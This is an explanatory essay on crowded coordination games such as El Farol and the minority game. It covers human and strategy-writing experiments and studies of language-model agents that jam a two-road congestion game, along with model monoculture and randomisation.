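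The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others go further in defending simple rules. They argue that a heuristic can be more accurate than a careful calculation, because a rule that ignores most of the available information also ignores most of the noise in it. Someone who closely studies five past attendance figures at El Farol, for example, may find a cycle that isn't there. On this ecological view, whether a heuristic is rational depends on how well it fits the environment in which people use it. In a crowded game, that environment consists largely of other people's rules, so judging a heuristic such as "stay where you are" requires knowing what the other players do.

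### Why another step of reasoning only changes the side

Many economists who doubt that people reason all the way to an equilibrium assume that people stop after a few steps. In a level-k model, level-0 players choose without considering anyone else. Level-1 players choose the best reply to level 0, level-2 players the best reply to level 1, and so on.

Suppose 101 people play the minority game, and level-0 players choose red 60% of the time because it comes first on the screen. A level-1 player expects red to be crowded and chooses blue. A level-2 player expects everyone else to choose blue and chooses red. A level-3 player chooses blue again, and a level-4 player chooses red. Level-1 and level-3 players make the same choice, so the level-3 player gains nothing from the two extra steps of reasoning.

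A level-1 player wins against a crowd of level-2 players as surely as a level-3 player does. To win, a player has to reason an odd number of steps more or fewer than most of the others, and a player cannot find out how many steps the others have taken by reasoning harder.

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) assumes instead that players expect the others to be a mixture of all the levels below their own. The number of reasoning steps per player follows a Poisson distribution, and an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. At that average, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 13% take three.

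With the same lean towards red, one-step players still choose blue. Two-step players believe that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one, so they expect 24% of the others to choose red and choose it themselves. Three-step players expect 48% on red and choose it too. Players who take four or more steps expect slightly more than half on red, so they choose blue. Overall, 51% of players choose red, compared with 60% if nobody had reasoned.

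Reasoning helps this population spread out because its members reason to different depths. If they all took one step, they would all be on blue. Camerer and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why the number of entrants in market-entry experiments comes so close to capacity even before anyone has had a chance to learn, a result that Kahneman said "looks like magic" to a psychologist. In their version, one-step players enter only if the market has room for more than half of the players. Two-step players enter smaller markets that one-step players avoid and stay out of some larger ones that one-step players crowd into. Little reasoning is needed, since an average of only about 0.7 steps best fits their 12-player entry data.

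The model is less useful when nothing distinguishes red from blue, because if level-0 players toss fair coins, both colors look equally good to players at every higher level. The model also does not include learning, so it describes a first encounter better than play after many rounds.

### How much a perfect forecast is worth

Even a correct forecast may help little in a large crowd. Suppose a driver in the two-road game could see everyone else's choices before setting out. If the other 49 drivers choose by coin toss, the driver's two possible journeys differ by about 9 minutes on average. A driver who chooses blindly gets the faster one half the time, so seeing the others' choices saves about 4.5 minutes a day, the most that any reasoning about them could save. This limit falls to 27 seconds with 5,000 drivers and to less than 3 seconds with 500,000.

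*Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) studies games in which payoffs depend on how many others make each choice and not on who they are. It proves that, with many players, an equilibrium survives even if they can move in turn, observe one another or revise their choices. Players who find out what the others did would rarely gain much by changing their own action. In a draft of the paper, Kalai (2002) mentions congestion games as one application and shows that the chance of a larger gain falls exponentially as the number of players grows.

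The result depends on each player having little effect on the others. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, illustrate this condition with people deciding whether to stay home or go out during a pandemic. Going out has a payoff of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of the others who are also out. If one of *n* people switches, nobody else's payoff changes by more than 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.001 in a town of 1,001.

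This supports the view that settling into a fixed heuristic is sensible. Once a large crowd has spread out across the roads, a driver who takes the same road every day out of habit loses only seconds. But it does not show that crowds spread out. If 470,000 of 500,000 drivers are on one road, any one of them could save about 70 minutes by switching while the others stayed.

The players must also choose independently, because a large crowd averages out private whims but not a common reaction to the same news. In another example from Gradwohl and Kalai, a television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. About two-thirds of the population know which it is and go out only if it is bad. The others don't care about television and want to be out only if fewer than half of the population is. However large the crowd, these others have much to gain from finding out whether the programme is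 good, because that determines whether two-thirds of the population go out.

### When a threshold keeps one choice decisive

Kalai's argument also requires payoffs to change gradually, as they do on the roads. In the minority game, they change all at once at the halfway mark. If the others toss coins, foresight is worth more in a large group than in a small one:

| Players | Chance of winning by coin flip | Chance of winning with perfect foresight | Chance that the others divide evenly |
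|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.25% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 101 | 46.0% | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| 10,001 | 49.6% | 99.2% | 0.8% |

Foresight fails only when the other players divide evenly, because whichever side the player joins then becomes the majority and loses. In those rounds, the player also decides which side wins. Even splits become rarer in larger groups, but only slowly. Multiplying the number of players by 100 cuts a player's chance of being decisive by a factor of 10, whereas it cuts a driver's effect on other people's journey times by a factor of 100. *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1996) shows that individual influence is greatest when a simple majority determines the outcome, as it does in the minority game.

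Individual influence shrinks here only because the others are unpredictable. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) illustrates this with coin tosses. One toss among many random ones has almost no effect on the distribution of heads, but if the other tosses are fixed, a single one can decide whether heads exceed 50%. Similarly, if 100 players have settled on fixed roles, fifty on each side, the remaining player decides the outcome of every round, like the one unsettled agent among Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners. The same would be true with a million settled players, split evenly. At El Farol, if 60 guests are already going, the sixty-first makes the bar too crowded.

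According to Kalai's draft, payoffs need to change gradually only near the outcome that players expect in equilibrium. The minority game and El Farol fail even this condition, because equilibrium attendance is right at the threshold, where payoffs change abruptly. A population that has settled there is therefore more sensitive to one person's choice than a population whose members decide by tossing coins.

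### Students who wrote down their rules

These calculations assume that the other players toss coins or have already settled. In Linde's strategy-writing experiment, later published with Sonnemans and Tuinstra as *Strategies and evolution in the minority game* (2014), participants tried to outdo one another's rules. Students in a demanding science programme at the University of Amsterdam first played the five-player minority game by hand, then wrote rules to play it for them over five weekly rounds. Each rule gave the probability of changing sides, based on up to five past periods.

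Before each deadline after the first, the students could test as many rules as they liked against random opponents from the previous week. A computer then ran 100 periods for every possible combination of five submitted rules. The five best rules earned between €15 and €75, and twice that in the last week. The first week had 42 entries, and each later week had between 32 and 36.

The students' rules had weekly averages between 31.1 and 32.3 points, with no steady improvement. The share of rules that beat the coin-flip average of 31.25 did not differ significantly from one half in any week.

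Individual rules varied widely around the averages. They earned between 29.3 and 34.7 points in the first week, and between 18.9 and 43.1 in the last. A group of five can't average more than 40 points, so the best rule in the last week must have been exploiting weaker ones. Rules that switched more often earned fewer points in every week except the second, and in the last week the correlation between switching and points was −0.88. Even so, the students did not steadily reduce how often their rules switched.

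Revising a rule often failed to improve it. Only 47% of the new rules would have done better than the student's old rule against the previous week's opponents, even though the students could test their rules against those opponents. Against the new opponents, 61% of the new rules did better than the old rule would have done, but this share ranged from 89% in the fourth week to 47% in the fifth.

The students averaged about 150 simulations a week, but those who ran more tended to rank better only in the fourth week. Students could also give up a sure €5 for a chance at extra prize money if they thought their rule would do well. They did this for about a third of the rules, but those rules did significantly better than the others only in the fourth week.

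One student used a computer program to work out the best reply to every possible history, producing rules of up to 246 if-statements. This is close to what a level-k player with unlimited patience would do. The rules won first prize in the third week but no prize in any other week. They were prone to mistakes (the first one accidentally never changed sides), but the more serious weakness was that they were replies to last week's opponents, who had since rewritten their own rules.

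### The same rule in different company

Linde sorted 107 distinct rules into six groups by how similarly they responded to the same histories, then simulated them in different company. The first column of this table describes the most typical rule in each group, while the other columns give averages for the whole group:

| Most typical rule | Periods with a switch | Points against all rules | Points against rules from the same group | Points against copies of itself |
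|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually switch after a loss | 54% | 31.2 | 20.5 | 16.3 |
| Almost always switch | 71% | 30.3 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| Toss a coin | 45% | 30.7 | 30.3 | 24.0 |
| Switch only after a win | 46% | 30.8 | 23.9 | 12.9 |
| Never switch | 17% | 34.5 | 36.6 | 27.6 |
| After a loss, switch half the time | 34% | 32.6 | 32.4 | 25.5 |

Rules that rarely switched did best against the full set. But "switch only after a win" took first prize in the last week, when many opponents tended to switch after a loss. If five copies of that rule played together, the two winners of a 3–2 split would join the other three. With all five on one side, nobody would win, so nobody would switch again and all five would score nothing for the rest of the game.

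The difficulty for the ecological view is that the contrarian rule was an excellent fit for one population but about the worst possible fit for a population of its own kind. The rules of all six groups did worse on average against copies of themselves than against the full set. Linde suggests that students designed their rules to exploit others without considering that the others might have similar rules.

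### What survived selection

In the evolutionary competition, every rule started with an equal share of the population. In each generation, rules that earned more points than average gained share and the rest lost it. The same four rules survived in all five runs. They averaged about 38.5 points out of a possible 40, and players switched sides in only about 8% of periods. The simulation involved no foresight, but it produced much better coordination than the students had achieved by revising their rules.

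The most successful survivor made up about 61% of the final population. It stayed after a win and switched with 20% probability after losing in a group of three or four. Another survivor switched only when all five players had chosen the same side. A third switched mainly after losing in a group of four, and the fourth never switched.

That last rule is a fixed role. It still had about 10% of the population after 500 generations, but it was earning less than the other three, more responsive rules, and Linde calculated that it would eventually disappear. Players who never move do well as long as others adjust around them, but five of them together can stay stuck in a bad split forever.

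The best rules from the weekly contests also died out, typically after about 50 generations. They switched only after at least two losses in a row, which works well when many opponents switch after every loss. Once selection had removed those opponents, rules that switched slightly sooner did better.

Coordination was also possible with frequent switching. When Linde removed the two groups of rules that seldom switched, the surviving rules changed sides in about 85% of periods and still averaged 37.8 points. Players who nearly always switch are as predictable as players who nearly always stay, so coordination seems to depend on whether others can adjust to them. These simulations can't show that people would converge in the same way, since people revise their rules instead of dying out.

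### One person against 94 programs

The students faced opponents who were all trying to improve. In *The Interactive Minority Game*, Laureti, Ruch and colleagues (2003) gave people much easier opponents. On a public website, one person at a time played against 94 computer agents of the standard minority-game type. Winners gained and losers lost points equal to the difference in size between the two sides, as in Marsili and colleagues' version. The site presented the game as a market, with a chart of the last 50 price movements. Hundreds of people played tens of thousands of rounds.

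People could choose among five markets. In the three easier ones, the agents remembered two, three or four rounds and tended to crowd onto the same side, so volatility was between 1.5 and 7.6. People almost always finished first out of 95. In the two harder markets, the agents remembered six rounds or had a mixture of memory lengths, and volatility was only about 0.25. Most people finished in the lower half, although some came near the top.

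People won in the easier markets by looking slightly further back than the agents could. Their choices followed patterns three rounds long against agents with a memory of two rounds, and patterns four rounds long against agents with a memory of three. These longer patterns remained because, as in Savit and colleagues' simulations, the agents remove only patterns that fit within their memory. No other player could exploit the longer patterns, so a person did not have to share them.

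In the harder markets, people largely ignored the history and repeated their last choice about 80% of the time. The best players repeated theirs even more often. Laureti and colleagues interpret this as support for Arthur's idea that deductive reasoning fails when a problem becomes too complicated. They also point out that these players did better than they would have by choosing at random.

Under the payoff rule, repeating the same choice may have been a sensible response to this market, whether or not the players understood why. A person who chooses at random always adds one to their own side, so they lose one point a round on average against agents who can't predict the choice. If the person keeps choosing the same side, the agents can learn to lean the other way, which reduces the loss. A better response was possible, since the computer agents generally scored higher and the history still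 contained a little usable information.

In the harder markets, the agents remembered more, so a person had to find longer patterns, but the swings were also smaller, so there was less to gain from finding one. The experiment can't separate these two effects. The website's visitors had also chosen to play, and may have enjoyed hunting for patterns more than most people do.

### When a forecast is worth making

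People beat the computer agents because the agents followed patterns that only the human player could see. The student with 246 if-statements had a precise forecast, but the opponents it described had already changed. A forecast is worth making only if the people it covers keep behaving as expected and not too many others are acting on it.

How many drivers can gain from forecasting depends on how strongly the others favor one road. Suppose some of the 50 drivers in the two-road game choose by habit, and three-quarters of these always take the north road. The rest forecast this and plan around it. If only two drivers forecast, they go south and take 42.4 minutes, while habitual drivers on the north road take 77.6. If ten forecast and go south, their advantage over the north road falls from 35 minutes to 16. If 18 forecast and divide in the best way, with 17 going south and one north, both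 roads take exactly an hour and forecasting no longer saves time. Drivers who find forecasting tiring would give it up before that point.

If all 18 forecasters follow the same reasoning and go south, the south road takes 61.6 minutes and the north road takes 58.4, so most of the habitual drivers get to work before them. The forecasters have predicted the habitual drivers perfectly, but they also have to predict one another, which is itself a crowded game. Another step of the same reasoning would only send them all north.

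## Do language-model agents and people respond to congestion in the same way?

Copies of one language model are likely to share their reasoning in this way. In August 2026, Ezaki and colleagues put 50 copies on the two roads. In September they put 480 people on the same roads, half in all-human groups and half alongside agents. When a traffic message warned that other drivers might follow its advice, the agents jammed one road and averaged about 95 minutes a journey. People in the all-human groups who saw the same message averaged about 62 minutes.

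### Four messages

As before, a journey takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, which is 60 after an even split and 100 if everyone chooses the same road. Each run had 50 agents and lasted 60 days. All the agents were copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode off. After a random first day, each agent saw its own last five journeys and, depending on the run, one of four things:

- no traffic report
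- yesterday's travel times on both roads
- a tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before
- the same tip, with a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the road might become congested

From day 6 onwards, Ezaki and colleagues measured the imbalance (the average distance of a road's share of agents from one half), the share of agents who changed roads each day, the average journey time, and how many agents took the road that had been emptier the day before. They counted a run as frozen if the imbalance was at least 0.25, at most 20% of agents changed roads on an average day, and the same road had the majority for at least ten days in a row.

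The table gives typical results from ten runs with each message:

| Message | Imbalance | Changed roads each day | Took yesterday's emptier road | Average journey (minutes) | Frozen runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.48 | 99% | 96% | 96.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Travel times | 0.23 | 66% | 69% | 71.5 | 0 of 10 |
| Tip | 0.13 | 71% | 54% | 64.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Tip and warning | 0.47 | 7% | 4% | 94.8 | 10 of 10 |

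Without a report, about 49 of the 50 agents were on the same road on a typical morning, and they switched to the other road the next morning. Agents who had a clear road usually switched too, so the rule "change roads after a slow day" would explain only the moves of agents on the crowded road. In one run, about four agents a day had the clear road, and at least 85% of them moved the next morning. Because nearly everyone else moved in the opposite direction, these few tended to get the clear road again.

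When travel times were not reported, the simple reinforcement learners that Ezaki and colleagues used as a baseline averaged 61 minutes, much less than the language-model agents. Reporting the times lowered the agents' average to 71.5 minutes but raised the learners' to about 91, because the learners all adjusted their estimates to the same two figures at once.

With the tip alone, the agents were only 3.6 minutes slower than drivers who choose by coin flip. Adding the warning raised their average travel time by another 30 minutes.

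### Staying put in a 47–3 split

In a 47–3 split, an agent who left the jammed road alone would cut its journey from 95.2 minutes to 26.4. Moving would still be faster if up to 21 of the other 46 agents on that road moved too. If 21 did, the agent would be one of 25 drivers on the emptier road if it joined them, and one of 26 on the old road if it stayed. An agent therefore has reason to stay only if it expects at least 22 of the others to move.

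Far fewer agents moved in the frozen runs, where only three or four of the 50 changed roads on an average day, and about half of those were returning to the jammed road. An agent that stayed because it expected a rush to the other road was overestimating that rush more than tenfold. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and none escaped the jam.

Giving agents more than five days of history did not help. In groups of 20, all five runs froze even when agents could see every journey they had made. Five more runs froze when the agents' five-day history also showed which road each day's message had named. Those agents could see that the message kept naming the same road while their own journeys on the other road stayed slow, which could happen only if the predicted crowd never arrived. They still averaged 99.6 minutes, slightly worse than agents without this information.

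Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning helped somewhat. The average journey fell to about 86 minutes, and two of five runs froze. But adding the same figures to the plain tip lengthened the average journey from 64 minutes to about 80, because too many agents rushed to the emptier road.

The wording of the warning also affected the results. A stronger warning produced an almost complete jam, and one paraphrase had the same effect as the original. Another paraphrase said only that drivers "could shift over" and that the road "may not stay clear". Journeys then averaged 83 minutes, and none of the three runs froze. The agents may have read this version as a weaker forecast, or the new phrasing may have affected them for some other reason.

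### When the message changes

In five runs, the agents received plain travel times instead of the warning from day 31. At least 96% of them immediately took the road that had been almost empty, which jammed it. The swings then shrank, and journeys averaged between 67 and 74 minutes from day 36 to day 50.

In five other runs, the change went the opposite way. On the first day with the warning, no agent took the named road, and every journey took 100 minutes. Journeys later averaged 91 to 96 minutes.

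A different message could move almost all of the agents overnight, so they had not simply kept to a road out of habit. The earlier comparison between the tip and the tip with a warning isolates the effect of the warning, but these changes do not, because Ezaki and colleagues replaced the whole message instead of deleting one sentence.

Warning a minority of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. When 12 of the 50 saw the warning and the others saw travel times, journeys averaged 63.5 minutes. With 38 warned agents, the average was 78.4 minutes, longer than when all 50 saw travel times.

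The agents' average choices explain most of this. In runs where all the agents saw travel times, they took yesterday's emptier road about 70% of the time. In runs where they all saw the warning, they took it about 4% of the time. If 30% of a population behaves like the agents that saw the warning and the rest like those that saw travel times, about half of the drivers take each road. The two groups partly cancel each other out, like the players with opposite tables in the minority game. The real populations split less evenly than this calculation predicts, because it leaves out day-to-day swings.

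### Other models and longer reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both took the named road only about a quarter of the time without a warning, and 13% of the time with one. With the warning, average journey times rose by about 3 minutes to 88 minutes for Claude, and by about 5 minutes to 83 minutes for Gemini. No run of either model met the definition of freezing, but three Claude runs missed it only because slightly more than 20% of agents changed roads each day.

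The increase was small because the warning had two opposing effects. If *f* is the share of drivers who take yesterday's emptier road on a given day, the average journey in minutes is

60 + 160(mean of *f* − ½)² + 160 × variance of *f*

The middle term is the time lost to a steady lean towards or away from the emptier road, and the last is the time lost to day-to-day swings. With the warning, Claude lost 12.5 more minutes to the lean but 9.8 fewer to the swings. GPT-5.4 mini had less swinging to reduce, and it lost about 33 more minutes to its lean.

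To see whether the jam came from answering too quickly, Ezaki and colleagues varied how much reasoning the models did before choosing. They also tested GPT-6 Luna, which Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes as a lower-tier model for routine work, less powerful than OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra. The table shows averages over five runs for each setting and message:

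| Model and reasoning | Journey with tip (minutes) | Journey with tip and warning (minutes) | Frozen with tip | Frozen with tip and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | 65.2 | 94.0 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, none | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

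With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini no longer jammed, although the warning still made its journeys longer in every pair of runs. Luna, however, jammed only with reasoning on, and then even with the plain tip. Medium reasoning is Luna's default, so anyone who used the model without changing its settings would get the jam.

Luna did not need the warning, perhaps because it worked out for itself that others would follow the tip. In one run with the plain tip, 88% of its stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. But if all 50 copies take this extra step, they jam the other road. Longer reasoning helps here only if it leads copies of the same model to different answers, or makes them unsure enough to choose at random.

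### People on the same roads

The first 240 people played in twelve rooms of 20, for 40 days each. People in six rooms saw the previous day's travel times, and people in the other six saw the tip with the warning. On most days they had ten seconds to choose, and they could earn up to £2 on top of a fixed payment of £4.50 by keeping their own journeys short.

People averaged 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning. Twenty people choosing by coin flip would average 62.0. GPT-5.4 mini agents, also in groups of twenty, averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

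Six rooms per message are too few to rule out a small effect, and no human room was given the tip alone. The experiment therefore cannot show how the warning sentence affects people, although it does show this for agents. But no human room came close to a jam. The most uneven one had an imbalance of 0.10, compared with about 0.47 among agents who saw the warning.

Most participants said the message had influenced them moderately or strongly. Asked how they usually responded to the tip and warning, 38 of 119 said they took the faster-looking road, and 47 said they took the other road because they expected others to switch. Many people thus reported the same reasoning that jammed the road for the agents. It did not cause a jam in their rooms because other participants did the opposite, much as direct and contrary responders made opposite choices in earlier route-choice experiments.

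### Differences between individuals

The contrast is clearer in individual choices. With the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents took the named road on fewer than 10% of days, compared with 11 of 120 people. Another 9 people took it on at least 90% of days, and people took it on 51% of days on average.

Even if every driver had the same 50% chance of taking the named road on each of about 30 days, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in how often they took it. Among people who saw the warning, the standard deviation was 27 points, three times as large. Among the agents it was 3 points, which is what luck would produce among identical drivers who hardly ever take the named road.

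Differences between people also lasted. Ezaki and colleagues compared how often each person took yesterday's emptier road in the first and second halves of the game. The correlation was 0.73 with travel times and 0.81 with the warning. For agents, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.23. An agent that took the emptier road more often than its copies in the first half was only slightly more likely to do so in the second, probably because most of the difference had been luck.

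Individual people were thus more consistent than individual agents, but they also differed more from one another. Ezaki and colleagues think these different habits may have kept the roads balanced, but they did not test this directly. If half of a room always followed the tip and the other half always avoided it, the split would be perfect. The actual rooms were no better balanced than if everyone had flipped a coin, so people's habits cancelled out only roughly.

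### Mixed rooms

The other 240 people shared rooms with GPT-5.4 mini agents. Each room had 20 drivers, of whom 5, 10 or 15 were agents. All 20 drivers saw the tip and warning. The people knew that some drivers were AI-controlled, but not how many or which ones. The agents' prompt did not mention that other drivers might be human.

| Agents | People | Imbalance | Average journey, people (minutes) | Average journey, agents (minutes) | People taking the named road |
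|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.07 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 5 | 0.26 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |

In every mixture of agents and people, the agents took the named road on at most 2% of days. With five agents all on the other road, a room splits evenly if 10 of its 15 people, or 67%, take the named road, and 65% did. With ten agents, an even split requires all ten people to take the named road. With 15 agents, the split is 15–5 even if all five people always take the named road, and the trip takes the agents 80 minutes and the people 40. The people in those rooms therefore did close to the best they could, both for themselves and for the room.

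In rooms with 15 agents, the share of people on the named road rose during the game, from 62% on days 2 to 5 to 95% on days 31 to 40. In rooms with ten agents, it rose from 64% to 87%. In rooms with five agents, it hardly changed.

People in the mixed rooms also reacted more strongly to their own results. They changed roads after 73% of slow journeys and 22% of fast ones, compared with 47% and 43% in the all-human rooms with the same message. A person who switched after slow journeys and stayed after fast ones would find the road the agents had left empty, without knowing why it was empty. People adapted well to the agents despite having little idea how many there were. In a final survey, they estimated that 63% of the players in their room were AI-controlled when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

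Journeys averaged 71 minutes in a room of people and 15 agents, much less than the average of about 96 minutes in a group of 20 agents. But the imbalance still delayed agents more than people, and each agent's journeys took almost twice as long as each person's. If agents like these chose roads for real commuters, people who chose their own roads would benefit from the delays of those who relied on agents.

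### Applying the three tests

The mixed rooms are a nearly ideal test of whether agents respond to others, because they put the same agents among very different companions. The agents avoided the named road whether the room had 15 people or five. With 15 people, this added almost no time to their journeys, but with five, an agent that switched roads on its own from a 15–5 split would have cut its journey from 80 minutes to 44.

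The agents can still look responsive while following a fixed rule. In rooms with only five agents, about 45% of them changed roads on an average day, but they never took the road that the message named. They switched because the message named the emptier road, which kept changing.

That rule also explains when agents changed roads in the all-agent groups that saw the warning. They changed after only 3% of slow journeys but after almost every fast one. The slow road was the one the message did not name, so an agent that always avoids the named road will stay on the slow road, and will leave the fast one if it ever gets there, whatever its journey times have been. By the standards of the earlier road experiments, these agents would be extreme contrary responders, which might suggest careful anticipation, but avoiding the named road is enough to produce the pattern.

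The agents responded more to their own results when they saw travel times. They changed roads after 77% of slow journeys and 46% of fast ones. This reaction does not require a forecast.

People passed the test in the mixed rooms, since they changed their behaviour when most of their companions became predictable.

**Depending on a forecast.** Adding one sentence about other drivers cut the agents' use of the named road from 54% to 4%, so their choices clearly depended on it. In one run with this warning, 89% of the agents' reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. About half mentioned both this and a slow journey of the agent's own, so slow journeys affected what the agents wrote even though they kept to the same road. Ezaki and colleagues counted these mentions by keyword search and did not examine how the reasons connected the two.

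The agents may still have taken the warning as simply a reason to avoid the named road, or to distrust the tip. The experiment cannot distinguish either response from real forecasting. It also does not show that people were forecasting, since they could have adapted to the agents by learning from their own journeys.

For as long as 100 days, the agents passed up a switch to a better road that would have saved them more than an hour a day. People in the mixed rooms increasingly took the better road. In the all-human rooms, switching would usually have saved little time.

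### Strategic but mistaken, or not strategic?

The agents may have been making a real forecast that happened to be wrong. They don't remember earlier forecasts that failed, and the message repeats the same prediction every morning. On this reading, the agents reason about one another afresh each day. Luna's behaviour fits this reading well, since its reasons often referred to other drivers when the message had made no prediction about them.

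A wrong belief can make a model play worse in this way in other games too. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined a model's internal activity while it played repeatedly against opponents with fixed strategies. One opponent copied the model's last move, so cooperation was the best reply. The model learned to cooperate when it had identified this opponent correctly. In almost half of the rounds it had not, and it then tended to retaliate and did worse.

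The other reading is that the agents were not strategic, because strategic play includes revising a forecast that keeps failing. The agents could see that their own journeys had been slow, and in some runs they could also see that the warning had named the same road for days, but they still avoided that road. A rule of avoiding any road named in a warning would produce the same behaviour without an estimate of how many drivers will switch.

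The agents' stated reasons are weak evidence for either of these readings. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared what three openly available models reported about hidden features of a game with what simple statistical tools could read from the models' internal activity. The reports were less accurate in four of five comparisons. The models also often failed to act on the information they apparently held. The best response to that information would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. So when an agent explains its choice by mentioning other drivers, the explanation may omit information the model holds and may not describe what caused the choice.

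Longer reasoning does not necessarily fix a wrong forecast either. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model that moved through a small grid with no other players. After reasoning, its moves agreed better with its apparent beliefs, and its estimated loss from acting against them fell by about 43%, but those beliefs had become less precise. Luna's reasoning may likewise have made it act more consistently on a poor forecast, though this is a guess because nobody measured Luna's beliefs.

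A more direct check would adapt the method of *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which asks a model what it expects its opponent to do and then calculates whether its action is a best reply to that belief. On the two roads, researchers could ask each agent how many of the others will switch. In a 47–3 split, an agent on the more crowded road that expects 30 of the other 46 to move is right to stay, and its only mistake is the forecast. An agent that expects two to move and stays anyway is not acting on its forecast. Asking again after several slow days would show whether the forecast changes.

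Without such answers, the second reading fits the frozen runs of GPT-5.4 mini better, because the agents' choices depend on a sentence about other drivers but hardly at all on what other drivers do. The first reading may still describe how an agent makes a single day's choice, and it remains more plausible for models that reason before choosing.

### Limits of the comparison

Every agent's prompt told it to think about how the other drivers might react to the same information, but the instructions for people did not. This may have encouraged the agents to second-guess the tip, and makes their references to other drivers less surprising. It cannot explain the difference between 64 and 95 minutes, since the agents received the same instruction with and without the warning. It could explain part of the gap between agents and people, but Ezaki and colleagues did not run the agents without the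 instruction.

Unlike the agents, people also faced a time limit and earned money for short journeys, and they played at different times from the all-agent groups. The mixed rooms are a fairer comparison because people and agents shared the same roads on the same days, but the rooms that needed more people filled up first. Imbalance was higher in the 15-agent room than in the 5-agent room in all eight sets of mixed rooms. The chance of this is 1 in 256 if the sets are independent and more agents make no difference. However, some sets shared recruitment periods, and treating those as linked leaves too few independent comparisons for a conventional significance test.

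The game is also very simple, with two identical roads and a result every day. All the models were small or inexpensive, so the results may not extend to more powerful models such as GPT-6 Astra. No run combined different models. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the jam to many copies of one model reacting alike to a shared message, a kind of herding that *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) studies in the minority game. If they are right, a population of different models should jam the road less often, provided the models respond differently to the same warning.

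## Do copies of one model make the same choice?

In the two-road rooms, people's different habits roughly cancelled out. But if copies of one model all answer a prompt the same way, every extra copy adds to the crowd on the same road.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model or algorithm. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can make overall results worse even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each user than the alternatives. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two firms whose AI agents screen the same job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can study either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If one agent studies CVs and the other studies letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both study the same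 type of document, they make the same mistakes and the figure falls to 69%.

### Copies with a reason to differ

Ballestero and colleagues tested whether models can avoid giving the same answer as one another. They asked 16 models to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a flower or a month. In one version, any valid answer would do. In another, the model succeeded only if a second player gave the same answer, and in a third, only if the second player gave a different one. They asked each model each question 50 times and calculated how often two answers agreed. They also asked 301 people, who were paired with other people.

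| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Give the same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Give a different answer | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies agreed about half as often when they had to differ as when any answer would do, so the models did respond to the task. In their written reasoning, they mostly discussed choosing something obscure, which was sensible, but copies often thought of the same obscure thing. When they had to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1.

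Copies of one model can't always avoid making the same choice. If a model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two copies with the same prompt agree with probability Σ*p*ᵢ², which is at least 1/*n* when there are *n* possible answers. This minimum is about 8% for choosing a month and 50% for choosing between two roads, where copies reach it only if each is equally likely to take either road. Further reasoning can't get them below the minimum, because both copies are equally likely to reach any given conclusion.

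Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models the other player was an identical copy helped very little, lowering agreement in the third version by 2 percentage points. Giving the copies different personas, based on the human participants' ages, jobs and education, made them agree less often, but people still did better.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026) also told models that they were playing against copies. On the paper's scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is an equilibrium benchmark and −1 is the worst joint outcome. In two-player games that reward players for choosing differently from each other, several downloadable models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, scored at least 0.86.

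Copies with identical prompts could not have come near Luna's score, because with two options they would choose the same one at least half the time. The prompts given to Luna's copies must therefore have differed. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a model that sees its number can follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". However, they also say the game had no player number that could break the tie, so this explanation is uncertain.

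### Can a model toss a coin?

Copies can reach the limit of 50% on two roads only if they can randomise. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to the highest temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, made almost no difference. If 50 drivers like these were each told to take the north road with probability 49%, which is close to ideal, all 50 would take the south road and need 100 minutes.

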